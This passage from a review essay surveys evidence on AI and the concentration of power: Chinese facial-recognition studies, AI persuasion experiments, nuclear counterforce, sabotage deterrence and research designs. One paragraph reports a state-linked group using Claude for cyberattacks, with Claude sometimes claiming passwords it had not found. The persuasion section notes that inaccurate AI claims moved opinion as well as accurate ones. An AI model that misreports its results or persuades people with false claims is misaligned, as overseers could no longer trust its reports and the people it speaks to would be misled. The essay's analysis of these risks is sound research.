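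Democracy may also have influenced conscription. The political scientist Margaret Levi argues that the spread of democracy changed conscription, because voters would not accept a system in which rich men could pay someone to serve in their place. We therefore can't tell which came first just from the fact that a country has both a mass army and a wide franchise. Conscription was clearly neither sufficient nor necessary for extending the vote, though it may have helped movements that were already demanding the vote.

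What happened when states stopped needing so many soldiers may be a better guide to the effects of AI. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of the great powers since 1600 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They argue that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, because they could move and supply huge numbers of men, and that precision weapons later made such armies less useful. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s, the United States in 1973 and France around 2000, and none of them took the vote away from the people they no longer drafted.

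This is good evidence that citizens of established democracies can keep the vote after the army stops needing them. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because all three countries still needed those citizens as workers and taxpayers.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best causal evidence on AI and repression is about policing. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the level of local government below the province. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

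They first asked whether unrest leads to purchases. After a quarter in which unrest was one standard deviation higher, a prefecture's purchases were 0.2 standard deviations higher. In the paper's raw counts, that is about 0.7 more contracts after 18 more incidents. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more in the quarter after it.

Local economic trouble might cause both protests and police software purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to predict unrest. Thunder, for example, can affect whether people gather on a day when there are protests elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. Estimates based only on these predicted differences in unrest were larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. The method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, so the larger figures may be partly due to the particular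 split used.

Whether the technology reduces unrest is harder to test, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. The researchers instead asked whether weather that favours unrest has a smaller effect in places that have already bought more AI. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (weather × AI)

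where AI is the stock of past police purchases, and weather is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. All three variables are in standard deviations from their averages. The estimate of b₂ is 0.92 and that of b₃ is −0.23. At an average stock of AI, one standard deviation of favourable weather therefore raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, it raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. When prefectures had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half.

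Buying AI also led local police forces to hire fewer officers a year later, with a larger share of the new recruits doing desk work instead of patrols. This is direct evidence that a government can use AI to manage with fewer people, though it still needed people for desk work.

The estimate for unrest is less certain than the one for purchases. In two of the four versions of the analysis, b₃ is statistically significant only at the 10% level. In the first version, the 95% range runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Prefectures also chose how much AI to buy, so those with more may have differed in other ways. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant reduction in unrest. But that estimate, −0.04, is not clearly different from −0.23. If the two estimates are independent, they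 differ by 0.18, with a standard error of 0.12.

The researchers do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, before chatbots became widespread, and cover one country that already had a large police force and strict limits on protest. Still, their study is much stronger evidence than a list of governments that own surveillance cameras.

The same team later collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*). China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. In their data, the average mature democracy made more deals to buy surveillance AI than the average autocracy or weak democracy (18 compared with 8.5), but fewer with China (1.6 compared with 2.2).

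Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of domestic unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern. The buyers' political institutions also tended to deteriorate in the same period. This does not show that the technology caused the decline, because a government seeking more control may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time.

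More recent reports document the adoption of AI surveillance but don't measure its effects. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a face-payment system in the Moscow Metro that police have used to identify people who took part in earlier protests. Researchers would need something like the weather test in each country to find out whether such systems reduce protest.

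### What an autocrat's data leave out

Dictators have trouble finding out what people think, because people who fear punishment hide their views and officials hide bad news. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make this problem worse, even if it analyses everything people write and do. They claim that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). People in a democracy can protest or vote when an automated system gets something wrong, but an autocracy suppresses these corrections, so its systems learn from data distorted by its own censorship.

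Suppose 40% of a province opposes a policy, but only a quarter of the opponents dare to say so online. A system that reads every post will find only 10% opposition, because the other opponents haven't posted their views. The government then arrests some critics. Opposition rises to 50%, but now only one opponent in ten speaks up, so measured opposition falls to 5% and the ruler concludes that the arrests worked.

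There is some evidence for the first step, that censorship can affect what software learns. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), they report that the software trained on Baidu Baike tended to associate ideas such as democracy with more negative words. Their study doesn't show that any ruler has made a worse decision as a result, and no study appears to have tested this on real decisions.

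The argument is compatible with the findings from Chinese prefectures. Facial recognition can identify a protester without revealing why she is there, so it doesn't depend on people being honest. A government could become better at stopping protests while understanding less about what caused them. If both accounts are right, places with a lot of police AI should have fewer small protests but more crises that take officials by surprise. Seven years of data on ordinary unrest may not be enough to show this. If researchers could get access to officials' internal forecasts of public opinion, they could also compare them with anonymous surveys.

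### Persuasion in experiments

If AI could persuade people to support a ruler, he would have less need to watch them. The strongest evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

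In the first three experiments, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, and the effects below are differences from that group.

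| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

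The advantage seems to come from volume. AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with similar changes in opinion, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

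The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

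These results fall far short of controlling a population. If a government got a tenth of all adults to have one such conversation, average opinion in the country would shift by about 1.3 points at first, and about 0.2 points of that shift would remain months later. The conversations would be cheap to run, but the participants in the experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Most people might otherwise close the chat window. Repeated conversations could have a larger or more lasting effect, but the experiments did not test this.

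The experiments also had only one side arguing at a time. In an election, each party could use AI, and much of the effect might cancel out unless a ruler could block his opponents' systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could also favor one side by deciding which positions their systems will argue for, even if everyone had equal access. But cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one. Agreeing more with a tax policy is also very different from obeying an order or accepting that an election will not take place.

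### Whether people can still act together

A ruler can prevent resistance without changing anyone's mind. People who oppose a government often stay at home because they don't know how many others would join them. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example of 100 people to show how much this can matter. The first person will protest alone, the second will join if one person is already protesting, the third if two are, and so on, so all 100 end up protesting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first protests, although the group's opinions have barely changed.

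This could explain how facial recognition reduces unrest in China without making the government more popular, since it may deter some people who would otherwise have joined protests early. It also fits a 2013 study of Chinese social media by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. They found that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

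AI could affect coordination in other ways. Automated accounts could make an unpopular government look popular, or make people doubt that the protesters they see online are real. If people get their news from private conversations with chatbots, they may know less about what their neighbours have heard. AI could also help people coordinate by translating between groups, summarising long documents or checking a minister's figures. The persuasion experiments don't cover any of these effects, because they measured participants' own opinions and not their beliefs about what everyone else thought.

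Rose Hadshar observed that this route to concentrated power has had little concrete analysis, and that still seems right. Researchers have studied persuasion, censorship and protest separately, but no study appears to trace how AI systems affect what people believe about one another and how those beliefs then affect what a government can do. Researchers could start by surveying people about what share of their neighbours oppose a policy and comparing the answers with the true share. If the errors grew as more people got their news from chatbots, people would be losing some of their ability to organise, even if their own opinions had not changed.

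## Whether a lead in AI gives military superiority between states

A ruler who needed few soldiers or officials at home would still face other states with armies and nuclear weapons. Some strategists think a large enough lead in AI would let a state overcome even a nuclear rival. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*, which a state has if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This is a much higher standard than winning conventional battles. A country with excellent drones might win a border war but still be unable to dictate terms to a rival that could destroy its cities.

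### From better AI to a disarmed rival

The route from an AI lead to such an advantage has five steps:

1. AI speeds up military research.
2. The research produces better weapons, sensors or cyber tools.
3. Industry builds them in large numbers.
4. The armed forces learn to use them together.
5. They defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents before the rivals can adapt.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but unevenly. Mathematics and computer simulation would speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A lead in AI should therefore improve hacking tools sooner than missiles, which engineers have to build and test.

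*Weapons and sensors.* In a scenario from OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), summarised by SLDinfo under the same title (2026), AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast, and by 2040 sensors reach a level nobody expected before the end of the century. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Defenders can't adapt quickly, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Construction of the first submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. But attackers also have to build satellites and missiles, so faster research helps them only if they can speed up production too.

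*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The forecast is based partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on production. If AI did all the work in the first two categories for free, total spending would still be between a third and a half of its present level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70–80%. Pimpale responds that the price of components includes a lot of design and testing. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Large savings are plausible, but a factor of ten is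 an optimistic reading of these accounts.

*Nuclear deterrence.* Pimpale lists six things an attacker must achieve together: stop the rival from launching as soon as it detects the attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival has four submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and a single survivor could destroy many cities.

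Missile defence could stop the few missiles that survive a first strike if interceptors were cheap enough. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. He says AI could reverse this ratio if the cost of an interceptor fell to $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold saving. The tenfold saving he forecasts would reduce the cost to $1 million, the same as the missile.

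AI could also help the defender to hide. Pimpale expects radar satellites to detect mobile launchers and the wakes of moving submarines, and underwater drones to follow the submarines. Burdette et al. (2026) are more doubtful about detection in their RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the study describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. More computing power would not necessarily defeat them, because it can't supply information that the sensors never collected. The defender also has the easier task, since hiding a few launchers may be enough to deter an attack.

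### Quality against numbers

In a conventional war, an AI lead might provide better weapons, more weapons or both. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how the two trade off. Suppose forces of size A and B shoot at each other, and each unit destroys α or β enemy units per hour:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

The sides are evenly matched if both lose the same fraction of their force at each moment. That means βB/A = αA/B, or

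αA² = βB²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of its units, so a force half the size of its enemy needs units four times as effective to match it.

ScienceBlog illustrates the RAND study with 300 autonomous jets fighting 950 enemy drones, where each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. A force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units, so the jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left (the square root of the difference), but 850 drones would have lost. The factor of nine is the estimated advantage of Germany's Me 262 jet over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. The RAND team thinks this is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can get against a sophisticated enemy.

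The study also estimates that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. Whether the cheap force wins for the same money depends on which law applies. In the *linear law*, which suits blind fire into an area or fighting one against one, strength is simply numbers times quality. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise. If the crewed jet is nine times as effective:

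| Law | Robots needed to match one jet | Cost compared with the jet |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 3 | 64% |
| Exponent of 1.5 | 4.3 | 92% |
| Linear law | 9 | 191% |

Real battles fit the square law poorly. *Lanchester combat models* reports that the law does not fit the 1943 tank battle of Kursk well, and argues that this is to be expected because the law describes constant slaughter without tactics, and armies in such conditions rarely keep accurate hourly records. Where good records exist, they usually describe a series of small engagements. The law also leaves out terrain, surprise, supplies and retreat, and it assumes a steady stream of fire, whereas missiles arrive in salvos that the other side may intercept. The law is useful for checking whether a claim about cheap drones is plausible, but not for predicting who would win a war over Taiwan.

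### Inventing a technology or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy. That takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Ding disputes a theory that great powers rise by being the first to dominate a new industry and collect its profits. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools across many industries. Japan's lead in consumer electronics in the 1980s did not make it the leading power, because American firms adopted computers more widely.

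Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that who benefits from an innovation also depends on how much money and reorganisation armed forces need to adopt it. Expensive innovations that need little reorganisation favour rich established powers. Those that require new units, careers and doctrine can favour newcomers, who have fewer old habits to protect. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the United States and Japan went further in building their navies around it. An air force run by former pilots might likewise buy excellent drones and use them only to support crewed jets. Burdette and his co-authors also expect the organisational challenge to be as large as the technological one.

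| Theory | Prediction for the United States | Prediction for China |
|---|---|---|
| First to innovate | Gains power for as long as its developers lead | Falls behind unless it overtakes them |
| Ding's diffusion theory | Gains if AI spreads widely through its economy, even if it loses the lead | Can overtake with slightly worse AI if it spreads that AI more widely |
| Horowitz's adoption theory | Can afford the equipment, but may struggle to reorganise around it | Gains if its forces reorganise faster |

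Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them. If so, the first two theories both imply that the United States has the advantage for now, but the first supports keeping advanced chips from China, while the second supports training engineers and helping ordinary firms adopt AI.

How fast AI improves may decide which theory applies. Suppose American AI is twice as capable as China's, but American organisations use it for 20% of the work it could do and Chinese ones use theirs for 50%. Multiplying capability by use gives the United States a score of 40 and China 50. If capability doubled every month, a four-month lead would make American AI 16 times as capable as China's. The scores would then be 320 and 50, and even complete adoption would raise China's only to 100. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly accepts that superintelligence could give a decisive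 military advantage under certain conditions, but says the leader would not necessarily gain one if AI spread gradually, like the technologies of the Industrial Revolution.

Fast adoption can also backfire. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries are competing for AI's gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country with the second-best systems could later overtake the leader if it handled failures better.

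### Evidence from tests and from war

The war in Ukraine provides the best battlefield evidence on drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They found that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, failed to reach their targets. These results show the value of cheap weapons in large numbers more than the value of AI, because people flew most of the drones.

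AI can guide a drone over the last stretch of its flight, where jamming often cuts the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Under Lanchester's square law, a fivefold improvement would be equivalent to having √5, or about 2.2, times as many drones. Her estimate does not come from a controlled trial, though, and the gain could shrink as the enemy adapts. Russia and Ukraine both use drones heavily, and neither achieved a decisive breakthrough in 2025.

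Most of the evidence on cyber conflict comes from tests. The UK government's tests of open-weight models, described earlier, suggest that a lead in hacking skills lasts only months. Real operations are harder to study. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to the report, AI did 80–90% of the work, but the group broke into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. This is a company's account of its own product, but it does show that a country can use a rival's AI against others, so a lead held by American companies is not automatically a lead for the American state.

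Simulations provide weaker evidence. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which frontier models made decisions in simulated nuclear crises. Such experiments can show how models reason about threats, but not whether leaders would follow the models' advice or whether a disarming strike would work.

### Threats to sabotage the leader

If a lead could become decisive, rivals would have a reason to stop the leader early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against its critics. The argument is roughly this:

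1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise not to use them.
3. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with lax security, so rivals can sabotage it.
4. Rivals will therefore threaten sabotage, starting with covert interference and escalating to physical attacks if necessary.
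5. A state that expects this will not bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to specific activities, above all fully autonomous AI research, and add inspections so states could see what their rivals were doing.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt the last step. A state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme falls to sabotage, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 units, sabotage costs the racing state 10, and sabotage works with probability p. The state will race if

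(1 − p) × 100 > p × 10

so the threat deters it only if p is above 91%. If sabotage cost the state 100 units, 50% would be enough, but attacks that damaging could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state keeps racing, because it would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. That is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim than deterrence.

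*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects the third step, arguing that neither the United States nor China has a credible threat short of using nuclear weapons. Iran's attack on data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which Clancy and Naugle cite, shows that drones can reach such buildings. But the Emirates have no nuclear weapons, and stopping an American or Chinese programme would require destroying much more than two sites.

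Another problem is knowing when to act. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and spies raise the alarm for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. About two-thirds of alarms would then be false. Hendrycks and Khoja quote David Abecassis's concern that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. They answer that most projections give months or years, and that poor information makes any AI race dangerous, with or without their proposals. They are right that any such race is dangerous, and inspections would reduce false alarms, but this answer doesn't show that adding threats of sabotage makes the race safer. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a country's AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals'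 AI-enabled weapons, so that coming second would be less disastrous.

### What governments keep secret

Researchers can study the early steps towards a decisive advantage with public information. They can use defence budgets and contracts to track whether weapons get cheaper, and exercises and reorganisations to track how quickly armed forces adopt AI. But most of the evidence on nuclear deterrence is secret, including how often navies can find submarines and how long they can follow them, how well interceptors cope with hundreds of missiles and decoys, and whether hackers have already entered a rival's command systems or data centres.

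States have reasons to keep secret how well nuclear forces can be tracked. A navy that could track enemy submarines would not want the enemy to change its tactics, and one whose own submarines were vulnerable would not want to invite an attack. In 2015 the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green used declassified material and interviews to argue that during the Cold War the United States had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better than most scholars believed. A lack of public evidence that deterrence is failing is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

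Governments' behaviour provides some evidence of whether a lead in AI gives military superiority. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrents to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. Researchers could record such changes, but some have other causes, and the rest would show only what governments believe, which may be wrong.

Better evidence would require giving an independent panel with security clearance access to exercises in which a navy hunts its own submarines, with the crews free to use decoys. The panel could then publish a range for the detection rate. Even a rough range would be informative. If four submarines are at sea, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each has an 81% chance of destroying them all, but with a 30% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is less than 1%.

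## Research questions and the methods that could answer them

Researchers can study many questions about AI and power with records that already exist or that someone could start keeping, though others, such as whether a navy can find enemy submarines, require secret data. Several groups have published lists of the questions they most want answered, but they have written less about what data would answer them or what results would change their minds.

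### What researchers and funders want to know

In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar names three things she wishes people understood better:

1. How much of the risk comes from people seizing power, how much from a gradual loss of human influence, and how much from governments and companies living on AI income.
2. How people might lose the ability to understand events and coordinate, and what could prevent this.
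3. What is bad about extreme concentration of power.

The first question matters in practice because people often work on remedies that address only one of the three routes. Hadshar thinks transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much compute, might help with all three. On the second question, she suspects there may be an early point of no return, because people who can't tell what is happening will probably fail to stop anything that follows.

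*Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, from the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, offered grants of typically $100,000 to $2 million a year in twelve areas and closed in July 2026. The areas include modelling threats, tracking secret agreements between governments and developers, oversight of AI in government, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, taxation in an economy that needs less labour, and AI tools for citizens. Together they cover all four of Mann's kinds of power. Stead and Hobbs propose using historical cases and current trends to assess how likely and severe each risk is.

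All of them propose ranking the routes to concentration of power and finding out where intervention would help most. Hadshar and Longview also call for closer monitoring of how powerful actors use AI, and more work on public understanding.

None of them directly addresses whether AI gives power to people who had little, because they start from the danger of concentration. Longview also treats as settled the disputed claim that dangerous concentration is less likely if allied democracies share the compute for advanced AI and stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. That may be true of power between countries, but building more data centres could also strengthen a few companies inside those democracies. In *Sense making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar leaves open how likely AI is to concentrate power and how likely it is to shift power to many AI systems.

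### Ten questions that data could answer

Narrower questions are easier to answer. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much language models help a user who wants to shift power. It also tests whether the help depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, whom the request affects, and whether the user is a person or an AI agent. It does not measure whether anyone gains power as a result, but it provides data on one step in that process.

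The questions in this table are similarly limited:

| Question | Actors compared | Kind of power | Data | Method | Disciplines | Result that would change someone's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI in a public agency change who decides? | Caseworkers, headquarters, supplier | Power over | Decisions, hidden AI recommendations | Staggered adoption | Public administration, statistics | Caseworkers decide as before, so AI centralises government less than critics fear |
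| Could soldiers and officials still stop a government by refusing to work? | Rulers, their staff | Leverage | Lists of tasks, results of exercises | Take staff out of an exercise and record what fails | Military studies, computer science | A few refusals still stop everything, so small groups would struggle to stage coups |
| Do groups keep political influence after their work loses value? | Workers, legislators | Power over | Jobs, laws, public opinion | Historical comparison | History, economics, political science | Most keep it, so gradual disempowerment is less likely in democracies |
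| Do customers who can't switch supplier get worse terms? | AI suppliers, customers | Leverage | Contracts, switching times | Compare renewals before and after a rival product appears | Economics, law | They pay no more, so dependence matters less than critics think |
| Does losing access to chips cost a developer its customers? | Developers with and without access | Power to | Model scores, prices, sales | Export controls as a natural experiment | Economics, engineering | It loses few, so compute is a weaker source of power than it seems |
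| Does AI help weaker parties win disputes? | Tenants, landlords | Power over | Outcomes of complaints | Offer AI help to randomly chosen tenants | Law, sociology | The gain disappears once landlords use AI, so cheap AI spreads little power |
| Do legislators avoid AI bills because they fear AI money? | Companies, legislators | Power over | Bills, drafts, interviews | Compare safe and contested nominations over time | Political science | Both groups sponsor as many bills as before, so the money intimidates few people |
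| Do chatbots make people worse at judging what others think? | Citizens, governments | Power to | Surveys about neighbours' opinions | Randomly assign sources of news | Psychology, sociology | Judgements stay as accurate, so people can still organise |
| Do AI models help some users gain power more than others? | Users of different nationalities | Power to | Models' answers | Standard requests, as in *PowerBench* | Computer science, political theory | All users get equal help, so models themselves add little bias |
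| How soon would officials notice a company's growing lead? | Developers, governments | Power over | Exercises, past incidents | Ask officials to detect a simulated lead | Security studies, law | They notice too late, so a company takeover is more likely than nonplus estimates |

Each answer would address only part of a larger argument. For example, a finding that soldiers could still stop an army would weaken the case that AI could enable coups, but it would be of little help in determining whether workers were losing influence.

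### Who decides in a benefits agency?

Suppose a benefits agency with 60 regional offices wants to introduce an AI system that recommends whether to approve each application. It can't install the system everywhere at once, so every six months it chooses 15 more offices at random to receive it. Researchers call this kind of rollout *staggered adoption*. The offices still waiting show roughly what would have happened without the system.

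The agency's records name the caseworker as the person who decided, both before and after adoption, so they can't show whether the system changed anything. To find out, researchers could run the system silently in the waiting offices, where nobody would see its recommendations. Take the applications that the system would refuse. If caseworkers refuse 70% of these on their own and 88% when they see the recommendation, its effect by Dahl's measure is

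0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18

Someone who looked only at offices using the system would see 88% agreement and might conclude that it made nearly all the decisions.

Researchers could also measure how much it matters which caseworker an applicant gets. If the agency assigns applications at random, strict and lenient caseworkers receive similar ones, so any difference in their approval rates comes from the caseworkers. Suppose this difference falls from 20 percentage points to 8 in the offices that adopt the system. It also falls in the waiting offices, from 20 to 18, perhaps because of new guidance. The estimated effect of the system is

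(8 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −10

percentage points. Caseworkers have lost more than half of the influence they would otherwise have had.

Caseworkers may have lost power over decisions to headquarters. Suppose a memo telling staff to be stricter used to raise refusals by 3 percentage points, because many caseworkers ignored it. With the AI system in place, headquarters can change the score an applicant needs, and refusals rise by 12 points. Measured this way, headquarters' power over decisions has grown from 0.03 to 0.12. The system's supplier has also gained power if its software updates can change who gets benefits without anyone at the agency requesting it. Researchers could check this by running the old and new versions on the same applications.

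The agency could also compare system designs by giving half the adopting offices a version that shows caseworkers its reasons and lets them overrule it with one click. If those caseworkers kept most of their influence, the loss in the other adopting offices would be due to the system's design rather than to AI in general.

Several things could make these results misleading:

| Threat | How it could mislead | Remedy |
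|---|---|---|
| Offices choose when to adopt | Offices where caseworkers were already losing influence might adopt first | Draw lots, or check that early and late adopters followed the same trend beforehand |
| New forms and training arrive with the system | They might cause the change | Give the waiting offices the same forms and training |
| Waiting offices copy the adopters | The effect looks too small | Record contact between offices and any change in rules |
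| Only difficult applications still reach caseworkers | Caseworkers seem more influential than they are | Include every application, whoever handles it |
| Early adopters are still changing | Later adopters look unaffected in comparison | Compare them only with offices that have not adopted yet |

In 2021 the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that, when places adopt something at different times, a standard method of estimating its effect partly uses early adopters as the comparison for later ones. If caseworkers' influence is still falling by 4 points a year in an office that adopted AI early, and falls by 5 points in a later adopter's first year, that comparison puts the effect at 1 point instead of 5.

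Sixty offices with 1,000 applications each would provide far less information than 60,000 independent decisions, because a manager's habits affect every application in an office. The study should run for several years, because caseworkers who rely on the system may gradually lose the skill to decide without it. A finding about benefits offices might not apply to a defence ministry.

### Export controls, history and simulation

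Because governments will not assign access to frontier AI at random, researchers have to find an outside event that affects some actors and not others, as Beraja and colleagues did with the weather in China. Export controls may be one such event. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, while developers in most other countries could still buy them.

The American controls on chip exports to China, introduced in 2022, are a *natural experiment* that could show how losing access to chips affects a developer's models, prices and customers. They can't show how much compute adds to a country's power, because China is a single case and much else about it changed after 2022. American officials also targeted China partly because of its progress in AI, so its developers may already have been developing differently from those in other countries.

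The controls also had loopholes. Nvidia soon began selling Chinese customers a chip with connections slow enough to stay within the limits, and continued until the rules tightened in October 2023. Suppose the controls were meant to halve developers' compute but reduced it by only 20%, and their models fell 4 points behind on some index. A researcher who used the official 50% would conclude that each 10% of compute lost set the models back 0.8 points, when the true figure would be 2 points.

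Historical comparison can cover changes that take decades, but researchers must choose their cases before they know how each one ended. To study whether workers keep political influence after their work loses value, they might include every occupation in Britain, France and the United States that once employed at least 1% of workers and then lost half its jobs within 30 years. One team could apply this rule, and a second team could rate each group's political influence over time without seeing the job figures.

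Even then, the answer would be rough. If 8 of 20 such groups lost influence, the estimated rate would be 40%, with a 95% range from 19% to 64%. The comparison could suggest what protected the other 12, such as unions or close elections, but it could not give the probability that AI will disempower people, because no past technology threatened nearly all jobs at once.

Simulations show what a set of assumptions implies. In the simulation from the post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, society's opportunity to intervene closes around 2027 under the main assumptions. The post says stable autocracy is more likely than not to be the default outcome, but also that it is probably wrong in specific ways, and it asks for criticism of its assumptions.

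In a simulation, the date by which democratic governments must respond to AI job displacement depends heavily on the speed of automation. Suppose AI has displaced 2% of workers and governments can no longer respond once it has displaced 20%. If the displaced share doubles every year, governments have 3.3 years left. If it doubles every two years, they have 6.6. The simulation can't establish which speed is right or whether 20% is the right limit, but it does show that researchers should measure the speed first.

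### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

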